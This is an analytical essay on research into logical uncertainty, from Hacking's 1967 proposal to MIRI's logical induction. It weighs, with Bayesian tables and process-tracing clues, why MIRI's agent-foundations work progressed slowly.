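In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed requiring a person to be consistent only within the limited set of sentences she is reasoning about. Pettigrew later extended Hacking's approach to learning. When the student completes a row of her table, she rules out some worlds and should update on this as she would on an observation. He also explained when ignorance is blameworthy. A theorem that Good published in 1967 implies that information that takes no effort to get never makes a person's decisions worse on average, so she should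 reason further whenever the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Someone who could reason without any effort would still have to be logically omniscient.

Hacking's standard is very permissive. It allows a probability of 10% for each possible value of the billionth digit, but also 99% for a 7, provided the other nine digits share the remaining 1%. Pettigrew also leaves open how people should do the reasoning that rules worlds out. Someone who wants to build a machine that handles logical uncertainty needs to know both which probabilities to assign and how to do that reasoning.

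### From random theories to the Benford test

In 2012 Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, published a procedure that gives every mathematical sentence a probability. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished collection implies it. A computer can approximate these probabilities better and better, unlike those that Hutter and colleagues defined a year later. But the method is not guaranteed to recognise a pattern before it has proved the individual cases. Under the standard rules of probability, P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Paul Christiano's 2014 report for MIRI explored ways to relax this requirement until someone has proved the implication, but left open what the probabilities should be before then.

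*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposed a concrete minimum standard. Its test uses an endless list of numbers so large that nobody could calculate their first digits. In many collections of numbers, about 30.1% begin with a 1, a pattern called Benford's law. An algorithm passes if its probability for "this number begins with a 1" approaches 30.1% as it moves down the list, assuming no quick method predicts the digits better.

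Six months later, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) approached the problem through logic. The goal was an algorithm that would respect relations between sentences before it could settle them. For example, it would give two incompatible claims probabilities that add up to no more than 100%, even before it could settle either one. Logical induction followed that September.

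### How logical induction works

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weakened the Dutch book argument differently from Hacking. They kept the bookmakers but limited how much computing the bookmakers could do. The set-up is a stock market:

1. Each mathematical sentence is a stock. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price of a share, so 10% means 10 cents.
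2. A theorem prover works in the background and publishes a longer list of theorems each day.
3. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a computer program that must work out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Only worlds that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out count as possible.
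5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

For instance, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and the prover publishes a proof on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk. After the proof, every share is worth $1 and the trader gains another 50 cents each day forever, so no logical inductor can keep that price.

A trader can profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a share of the sentence costs 40 cents and a share of its negation costs 50 cents, the trader can buy one of each for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1 back.

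Some sentences refer to their own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". That sentence is true and worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and worthless otherwise. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would have no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every strategy to change smoothly with the price, which guarantees a price at which the traders collectively neither buy nor sell.

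They also proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. It lists all polynomial-time traders and considers one more each day. It gives each a budget, reduces the weight of those further down the list, and merges them into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader cannot gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the merged trader's total gain can never exceed $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged one could too, so none of them can.

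Among other things, the criterion implies that a logical inductor can learn a pattern nobody has proved, long before a prover confirms each case. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each input takes far longer to run than the last, and there is no proof of the general rule. Anyone can quickly write down the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if checking it takes a million years. If the price of the day's claim kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect $1, gaining at least 10 cents each time. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so the price must eventually stay above 90 cents, and by the same argument above 99.

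A similar argument covers the digits of π. Suppose no quick method predicts them, so that about a tenth of the claims "the nth digit is a 7" are true and no trader can tell which. If the price on day n repeatedly fell to 8 cents, a trader who bought each time would earn an average of 2 cents a share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. Unlike Hacking's standard, this one requires the sensible person's answer, at least in the long run.

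### Why nobody uses the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute force, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on a question such as Goldbach's conjecture. No program can calculate in advance how long the algorithm will take to become confident of each theorem, because such a program could also decide which sentences are theorems, and that is known to be impossible.

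All the guarantees concern the long run, so they don't determine what price the billionth digit should have on any particular day. A market can set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, as long as it behaves properly afterwards. Nobody can watch a reasoner for a limited time and tell whether it meets the criterion, so people can't use the criterion to grade a real system, though they can check the theorems about logical inductors.

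### Fifty years against four

Academics worked on this problem for 49 years between the papers of 1967 and logical induction. MIRI and its associates needed about four years from Demski's procedure. Comparing the effort on each side takes some guesswork:

| | Academic epistemologists | MIRI and associates |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1967 to 2016 | 2012 to 2016 |
| People at any time | 10 | 4, plus a few outsiders |
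| Share of their time | A tenth | Half |
| Researcher-years | About 50 | About 10 |
| Plausible range | 15 to 150 | 5 to 20 |

For the MIRI column, I applied Garrabrant's average of four public agent foundations researchers to the period from 2013 and assumed that half their time went to logical uncertainty. That gives about seven researcher-years, to which I added three for university researchers such as Hutter's group. The academic numbers are my guesses from the size of the literature, since nobody has counted the hours. On the central figures, MIRI's side took a twelfth of the time and a fifth of the effort. Across the two ranges, academics used anywhere from slightly less effort than MIRI's side to thirty times as much.

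Much of MIRI's apparent advantage comes from the choice of problem. Logical uncertainty was one of six topics on the 2014 agenda, and people single it out because it went well, so treating logical induction as typical makes agent foundations look much faster than it was. If the speed of research on the six topics varied as much as the output of individual researchers in the earlier lognormal example, the fastest would typically be 3.4 times as fast as a median topic through luck alone. Dividing MIRI's fivefold advantage by 3.4 leaves about 1.5, which is well within the margin of error.

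MIRI's researchers also started from decades of academic work. Their notion of consistent probabilities came from a 1964 paper by Gaifman, and they described their approach as quite similar in spirit to Hacking's. The idea of combining many simple predictors came from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, and three computer scientists had published a learning method based on prediction markets in 2012. MIRI could also use the theory of polynomial-time computation, which was only just beginning when Savage and Hacking wrote. Some of the academics' 50 researcher-years should therefore count toward MIRI's total too, and leaving them out makes MIRI look faster.

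The sudden progress also owed a lot to Scott Garrabrant, who was the first author of the Benford paper, *Inductive Coherence*, *Logical Induction* and a paper on delayed feedback, all within eleven months. MIRI hired him as a research fellow during roughly the same period. If MIRI had hired someone else, the team might not have produced a comparable result that year, so part of its speed reflects his ability rather than the usual pace of work on logical uncertainty.

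### Did they solve the same problem?

Philosophers mostly wanted to know when a person's uncertainty about logic is reasonable, while MIRI wanted to describe an ideal reasoner that a computer could in principle run. By the philosophers' standard, Hacking had a promising answer in 1967. Few philosophers were looking for logical induction, so treating the next 49 years of their work as a failed search for it makes academics look slower than they were, and MIRI faster by comparison.

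Logical induction also helps less with some of the philosophers' questions. Garber wanted to explain how a newly invented theory gains support from old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but it "invents" theories only by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that this is a weak answer.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction has the first 12, though MIRI's researchers designed it for only two of them. These were that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow from them. They took this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory.

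Of the remaining five, logical induction lacks efficiency and the ability to direct its computation to useful questions. It may give reasonable answers about impossible suppositions, but nobody had proved that it does. Functional decision theory's main gap is the lack of an account of such suppositions, and logical induction, MIRI's greatest success in another part of its agenda, did not fill it.

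### What people built on it

Soares had set MIRI the "very ambitious" target of developing a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it reasons about. A naturalised version would be part of that world. In its 2016 fundraising post, MIRI called logical induction a promising step towards this goal. MIRI had still not published a theory of such an agent when its agent foundations team left in 2024.

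A critic who commented on that post doubted that MIRI's research was much good, and bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable. The critic lost the bet, but the dispute over whether logical induction helps to align AI systems never ended. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's own researchers, called logical induction only "an early attempt" at a theory of prediction that includes mathematical uncertainty.

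Others did develop logical induction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommended improving the model as a route to a general theory of reasoning with limited resources. If such a theory could predict the results of machine learning experiments, researchers would not need to run them. Andrew Critch, one of the paper's two authors, had helped create logical induction.

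*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) extended similar ideas from belief to choice. It requires an agent to keep testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and to follow those that predict high rewards and turn out to be right. Demski wrote it with Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, both computer scientists outside MIRI. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) called logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and used it as a starting point for bets on claims that can never be proved or disproved.

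Ten years after the original paper on logical induction, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presented the idea to mathematicians as one answer to a limitation of FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove its opponent will. FairBot needs to find a proof within its budget to cooperate, while a reasoner that uses probabilities could also respond to strong evidence.

Most of this work comes from computer science and AI safety. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, was presented at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge and related the result to the work of Good, Hacking, Garber and Eells. Three years later, Pettigrew discussed the same problem and drew on Good, Hacking and Garber, but cited neither paper. If epistemologists had regarded logical induction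 as the solution they had been waiting for since 1967, a paper on logical ignorance would probably have mentioned it. However, one omission is weak evidence, and Pettigrew may have been interested in a different question.

### A branch that moved steadily

Progress was much smoother in a nearby part of epistemology. In 1998 James Joyce, who also worked on causal decision theory, published an argument for the laws of probability that involves no betting. It starts from the idea that beliefs should be as accurate as possible. Suppose Ann is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

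- Ann, whether or not it rains: 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52
- 50% for each claim, whether or not it rains: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

Ann could be more accurate in every possible case by changing her confidence to 50% and 50%. Joyce argued that anyone whose confidence breaks the laws of probability can likewise become more accurate in every possible case by changing it.

Critics asked why anyone should measure inaccuracy like that. If three horses run and exactly one will win, a person with no other information might give each a probability of one third. Her squared errors add up to 0.67, while someone who gives every horse a probability of zero has squared errors that add up to 1. Using absolute errors instead, her total is 1.33 and the other person's is still 1. By that measure, being certain that no horse will win is more accurate than giving each an equal chance, even though one must win.

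Philosophers working on these arguments largely settled on measures that are strictly proper, which means that anyone who obeys the laws of probability expects her own probabilities to be more accurate than any alternative. Squared distance, unlike plain distance, has this property. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved the main result for a wide class of strictly proper measures. Others derived the standard rule for learning from evidence, and Pettigrew's 2016 book developed the approach at length. His paper on logical ignorance combined it with Hacking's idea. Accuracy arguments normally require logical omniscience too, but they don't if one compares accuracy only in worlds that the person has not ruled out.

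The field also corrected a mistake quickly. In 2022 Pettigrew published a version of the theorem that dropped an assumption about how errors add up. Michael Nielsen, another philosopher, showed that the proof was wrong and published a correct one the same year.

### Did a clear standard make the difference?

Philosophers in the same departments worked on accuracy, logical omniscience and Newcomb's problem, and some worked on more than one, so differences in salary or ability cannot explain much of the difference in pace. Academic decision theory doesn't allow this comparison, because its central dispute stayed both difficult and hard to check throughout. The rapid progress on accuracy is some evidence that agreed standards speed up research. After Joyce's paper, philosophers knew that proving his result from weaker assumptions would count as progress, and they could check one another's proofs.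 Researchers on logical uncertainty had no agreed standards, and Garrabrant and colleagues called this a major obstacle.

But the accuracy problem was probably easier as well. De Finetti had proved an important case of the theorem decades before Joyce, and the later proofs rely on well-understood geometry, whereas anyone working on logical uncertainty runs into the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered. Effort differed too, probably because philosophers moved into work on accuracy when they saw it producing results. Checkability therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

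MIRI's own record shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The Benford test gave its researchers a clear target, and a far more general criterion followed within a year. Hiring Garrabrant explains the timing equally well. The test was also easy to pass for the wrong reasons, since a program that always answered 30.1% would pass.

It was also hard to check whether one standard was better than another. Gaifman wanted a reasoner who has seen every example of a general law to become certain of it. Hutter and colleagues kept this requirement, which made their probabilities impossible to compute, even approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues gave it up so that a computer could run their algorithm. Sawin and Demski proved that no theory can have both properties and also meet some other modest requirements, but no theorem settles which property to give up. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time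 traders largely for mathematical convenience.

MIRI still turned part of a vague question into mathematics that others could check and extend, with a small team and little money. This counts against the view that such work required much more money. It also shows how research can make a subject easier to check.

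## How far should the record change anyone's mind?

MIRI's record cannot show which of the possible causes made research slow, but it can make some of them more or less likely. The size of that change depends on how surprising slow progress would have been under each cause. In late 2021, two researchers who wanted much the same theory argued about this in public, and one of them gave a rough estimate of how much the record should change anyone's mind.

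### Wentworth and Garrabrant on MIRI's slow progress

John Wentworth posted a plan for finding a general theory of agency that would cover bacteria and markets as well as AI systems. He thought the plan had better than even odds of working in time, partly thanks to other people's research, and expected a workable set of questions and tools within about five years. MIRI had already spent most of a decade on agent foundations without reaching such a theory, so he had to explain why he was more hopeful.

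Wentworth's explanation was that MIRI had mostly asked different questions. It wanted to know how to build an AI system with particular properties, such as values that stay the same when the system modifies itself. One of his examples was MIRI's work on agents that build successors, which he saw as a simple model of evolution. Agents make slightly different copies of themselves, and researchers can compare the results with what evolution actually does. MIRI instead used proof systems that prove things about other proof systems, and he thought nobody would choose to study evolution that way. He expected a general theory of agents to be easier to find than MIRI's narrower one, because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data for it.

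Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, disagreed. He thought MIRI had always aimed at agency in general, even though nearly all the people changed from one era to the next. His evidence was the proof-based models, which look very different from real agents. He argued that a team interested in one particular kind of agent would have rejected these models, and that MIRI used them because it could say something about them. He added that MIRI's papers made the research look more focused on AI than it was. As far as he remembered, *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI before editing.

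Wentworth accepted that some vision of a general theory lay behind all this work, but he did not think finding it had been the main goal. Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, were mostly about how people can think better. The proof-based models were examples to learn from, and nobody seemed to have intended them as the theory itself. The logical induction criterion would probably apply to a bacterium, but it would add little to what older theorems already implied about one. *Embedded Agency* came closest, but Garrabrant had started it from MIRI's existing research problems, not from a survey of different kinds of agent. Wentworth concluded that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that the field is very difficult. He also reported that his own, more direct attempts were going well, though he was not a neutral judge of them.

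Garrabrant then suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as he would if MIRI had done exactly his kind of work "for half as long". Garrabrant did not consider this a large update, given his estimate of about four researchers on average. He also thought the subject might well get much more attention over the next decade than it had in the last. Wentworth did not dispute the estimate.

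Four researchers working for a decade make 40 researcher-years. Garrabrant's discount reduces that to about 20, which is a minimum because the claim was "at least as much". Four doctoral students do that much work during a five-year degree, and few mathematicians would call a problem very hard because four students had failed to solve it. Twenty researcher-years is also about 4% of the 500 that academic decision theorists may have spent on similar questions, likewise without reaching a general theory.

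Later in the discussion, Wentworth gave another reason for a small update. He expected that solving MIRI's problems would require finding much of the general theory, but that someone could find the general theory without solving them. If so, MIRI was attempting something harder than what Wentworth wanted, so its failure is weaker evidence about the easier task.

### Christiano on MIRI's failures

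In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano objects that Yudkowsky's confidence about how hard alignment is comes largely from his own experience working on it. Christiano discounts that experience, including MIRI's failed search for a formula for corrigibility, because he doubts MIRI's ability to solve problems.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that view of MIRI. Suppose someone starts out thinking a formula is as likely to exist as not. If none exists, MIRI was certain to fail. If one exists and MIRI had a 10% chance of finding it, MIRI had a 90% chance of failing. MIRI's failure then raises the probability that no formula exists from 50% to only 53%. If MIRI had a 50% chance of finding an existing formula, the same failure would raise it to 67%.

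Wentworth called MIRI the best organisation at this kind of work, so he might choose a higher number than Christiano. But the best of very few organisations could still have a low chance of success. Christiano concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard.

### Four explanations of one slow decade

The same kind of calculation works for the whole record. We start with four hypotheses about research like MIRI's, assuming that exactly one is true and that all four are equally likely at first. The probability that a team like MIRI's would make slow progress over a decade is different under each hypothesis. To update the probability of a hypothesis, we multiply its starting probability by the probability of slow progress under it, then divide by the sum of all four products.

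| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of slow progress | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team is enough | 25% | 0.30 | 0.0750 | 10% |
| Low checkability slows the work | 25% | 0.90 | 0.2250 | 31% |
| Too few people worked on it | 25% | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 27% |
| The problems are very hard | 25% | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 32% |

The record counts clearly against the idea that a small team is enough, lowering its probability from 25% to 10%. It barely separates the other three ideas. Their order depends on small differences between invented numbers, and nobody knows enough to justify choosing 0.95 over 0.8.

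Two people who favour different explanations for MIRI's slow progress can both honestly claim that its record supports their view. Suppose one person starts with 60% on low checkability, 15% each on too few people and very hard problems, and 10% on a small team being enough. Slow progress raises her confidence in low checkability to 65%. Someone who starts with 60% on too few people and 15% on low checkability ends with 61% on too few people. But the support comes mostly from ruling out the idea that a small team is enough, which neither of them believed, and it does nothing to settle their disagreement.

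Slow progress would favour low checkability over too few people by three to one only if it were three times as likely under low checkability. If its probability is 0.9 under low checkability, it must be 0.3 under too few people. A team of four would then have had a 70% chance of making good progress even if the field badly needed more people, and hardly anyone who thinks the field was short of people would accept that. People proposed each of the three explanations because it would account for slow progress, so all three predict it.

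Garrabrant's discount can also be applied here. If a small team is enough, the table gives a 30% chance that ten years would still pass without good progress. If success is equally likely to come in any year, the chance of five years without good progress is √0.3, or about 55%. If we also take the square root of the table's other three numbers and repeat the calculation, the probability of the small-team hypothesis falls from 25% to 16%, instead of to 10%. The other three hypotheses end up between 27% and 29%.

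The table leaves out combinations of causes, such as problems that are both very hard and hard to check. Slow progress would be at least as likely under these combinations as under the single causes, so adding them would split the remaining probability among more explanations without making it easier to tell the causes apart.

### Pessimistic leaders and a satisfied employee

Soares and Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from MIRI's experience, and some people treat their pessimism as expert testimony. In one online discussion of neglected approaches to AI safety, a participant argued that MIRI had plenty of money for technical research but had decided it was not worth funding, and that MIRI's leaders had enough experience for their judgement to count. Another participant agreed that the work MIRI had funded was unlikely to produce many useful results, but objected to extending that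 judgement to all of agent foundations. This participant thought several approaches still looked promising, including singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and believed that Yudkowsky and Soares had never paid attention to most of these approaches.

The leaders had seen the unpublished results, so their opinion carries some information that the public record lacks. But it also rests on the same slow progress, so anyone who updates on the record and then again on the leaders' pessimism counts part of the evidence twice. They were pessimistic about getting results before AGI arrives, and that pessimism fits all three surviving hypotheses.

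MIRI researchers' past judgement is a mixed guide. Soares made ten forecasts of MIRI's progress for 2015 and 2016. MIRI graded half of them as exactly right, but in the largest error he expected too little progress. Christiano complains that when a technique fails, Yudkowsky too readily becomes pessimistic about all research on it, even though future researchers could choose a better version. Christiano also points out that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson. One wrong prediction about physics is weak evidence about his judgement of alignment research, but the complaint about techniques applies directly to agent foundations.

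One MIRI employee, speaking personally, was much more positive, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee was defending MIRI to sceptical donors and offered no measure of success, even though one donor had asked how MIRI could tell that a project had achieved its goals. The claim is still reasonable if the goal was deconfusion, since other researchers have built on logical induction and other work by the team.

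If the employee is right, the record does not clearly show slow progress, and the calculation has to allow for that. Before anyone looked at MIRI, the four hypotheses together implied a 74% chance of slow progress, the sum of the products in the table. Someone who is still only 74% sure of slow progress after reading the record has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true. If they are 90% sure, the probability that a small team is enough falls to 16%. How much the record should change anyone's mind therefore depends largely on whether they judge progress by a strict standard (a general theory of agency) or a generous one.

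### Clues that only one cause would leave

"Slow progress" is a very coarse description of eleven years, and a more detailed one might make it easier to tell the possible causes apart. Political scientists often study single cases by process tracing, which means following events step by step and looking for details they would expect from one cause but not from its rivals. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such clues into four kinds.

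| Kind of clue | If investigators find it | If they don't | A possible example at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly supports an explanation | Slightly weakens it | A researcher grumbles about a lack of feedback |
| Hoop | Keeps an explanation alive | Rules it out | For lack of money: MIRI could not afford people it wanted to hire |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supports an explanation | Hardly matters | A memo that ends a promising project because there was nobody to do it |
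| Doubly decisive | Confirms one explanation and rules out the rest | Rules it out | A complete log of delays, nearly all with one cause |

The strength of a clue depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the others. Suppose investigators found a clue that had a 60% chance of turning up if low checkability was the problem and a 10% chance under each of the other hypotheses. That clue would raise the probability of low checkability from 31%, the figure in the last column of the earlier table, to 72%. The slow decade had raised it only from 25% to 31%.

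Such probabilities are a matter of judgement. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give step-by-step guidelines for this kind of calculation but warn that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously. They still consider the exercise useful because it can show exactly where two scholars disagree.

In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones at MIRI. Once it also had two years of reserves, MIRI would spend any further money on prizes for open technical questions. Under that plan, even a very large donation would not have given MIRI more than about 17 researchers.

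The money began to arrive in 2017, when MIRI raised about $5.8 million and spent just under $2.1 million. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI told donors that it could expand the research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires". Fundraisers have good reason to emphasise a lack of money, so this admission that growth depended on hiring is fairly convincing. By the time of *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), which included Soares's verdict on the 2017 programme, MIRI considered its funding good and held no winter fundraiser.

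An explanation based only on money therefore fails a hoop test from 2017 onwards, but it remains possible for the earlier years. In 2016, for example, MIRI missed its first fundraising target, and staff had to spend more time raising money at the end of the year.

A shortage of suitable people is more plausible. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) recounts that the research team doubled from three to six in 2015, when Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant joined and Soares moved to a non-research role. Three of the four newcomers co-wrote the five-author paper on logical induction, which followed in September 2016. We would expect this if a lack of people had been holding the research back. But MIRI may instead have hired the right person for a problem that was ready to be solved.

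Of the projects in the public record, MIRI's machine learning agenda comes closest to having ended for lack of staff. In a mid-2017 newsletter, MIRI linked a change in research priorities to four new researchers joining and Taylor and LaVictoire leaving. In its review of the year, MIRI reported that the largest reason it had spent less than planned was that the people on this agenda had left, so it had the money to continue. They may have left because the work was going badly, or the work may have stopped because they left. Because it is unclear which happened, this is only weak evidence, and it comes from a neighbouring agenda.

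The most relevant clue that MIRI's research was hard to check is its 2016 dispute with Open Philanthropy's reviewers over whether its results counted as progress. MIRI (2016) suggested that if the reviewers could not see the importance of the two papers that led to logical induction, either MIRI had explained them badly or their importance was "inherently difficult to assess" from the papers alone. MIRI was "extremely pleased" with its year of agent foundations research. For one especially technical paper, Open Philanthropy used a single external reviewer because so few people had the right background.

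This evidence shows that outsiders struggled to check MIRI's work, but not that the difficulty slowed the work down. MIRI's researchers ignored the unfavourable verdict and published logical induction within weeks of the grant announcement. The dispute did affect their funding. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives the difficulty of evaluating the technical quality of MIRI's research as one reason Open Philanthropy did not make a larger grant in 2016.

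That is nearly conclusive evidence that low checkability reduces funding. The effect was limited, though, because the larger grant came about a year later. Four to six extra researchers for one year would have added four to six researcher-years to the decade's total of about 40. The loss could have been more serious if one of them had contributed as much as Garrabrant.

The difficulty of checking its research could also have slowed MIRI by letting its researchers pursue mistakes for years. A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation*, an essay about how to use theories of agency, recalled that MIRI gave up largely because deconfusion "was so slow" and everyone was "so fundamentally wrong about the basics". The commenter had helped write a paper on how MIRI's research might reduce risk. Long-lasting mistakes about the basics are a plausible sign of poor checking, but they are also common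 in young and difficult subjects, and the commenter did not identify the mistakes or say how long they lasted.

Soares's forecasting method is a small hint in another direction. According to MIRI, he based his 2017 forecasts on how many hours researchers would put into each area and how easy he thought progress would be. That description includes no separate allowance for how hard results are to check. However, he may have counted poor feedback as part of difficulty, or not noticed its effect.

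At least one result is a clear sign that the research itself was hard. Sawin and Demski proved that no theory of logical uncertainty can have certain attractive properties together. More staff or better reviewers could have helped MIRI discover this limit sooner, but nothing could have removed it.

Clues are much scarcer after 2017. MIRI stopped publishing by default, a decision it explained in its *2018 Update* (2018), so outsiders could no longer treat the absence of a clue as evidence. A project might have ended for lack of staff, or because of an error that nobody had caught, without any public mention.

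### Three clues weighed together

The calculation used for the slow decade can also include the clues. The probabilities below are rough guesses, and the calculation treats the clues as independent of each other under each hypothesis.

| Clue | Small team is enough | Low checkability | Too few people | Very hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute in 2016 over whether results counted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
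| Logical induction soon after the team doubled | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Proof that attractive properties conflict | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the slow decade alone | 10% | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| Probability after adding all three clues | 11% | 32% | 29% | 28% |

With these guesses, the clues almost cancel out. The dispute favours low checkability, the conflicting properties favour very hard problems, and the success after the team doubled favours both hypotheses about team size.

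A different guess about the dispute would change the result considerably. If such a dispute had only a 20% chance of happening under the other three hypotheses, instead of 50%, the probability of low checkability would rise to 54% and that of too few people would fall to 20%. Two people who agree on every other number could therefore differ this much over how likely each hypothesis is.

Choosing between 20% and 50% requires knowing how often experts disagree about the importance of new work that they can easily check. Mathematicians who accept a proof can still disagree about whether the theorem matters, and MIRI's reviewers mainly questioned the importance of its results. MIRI also worked outside academia on problems that few people knew, so its reviewers might have been unimpressed even if the work had been easy to check. Both points favour 50%.
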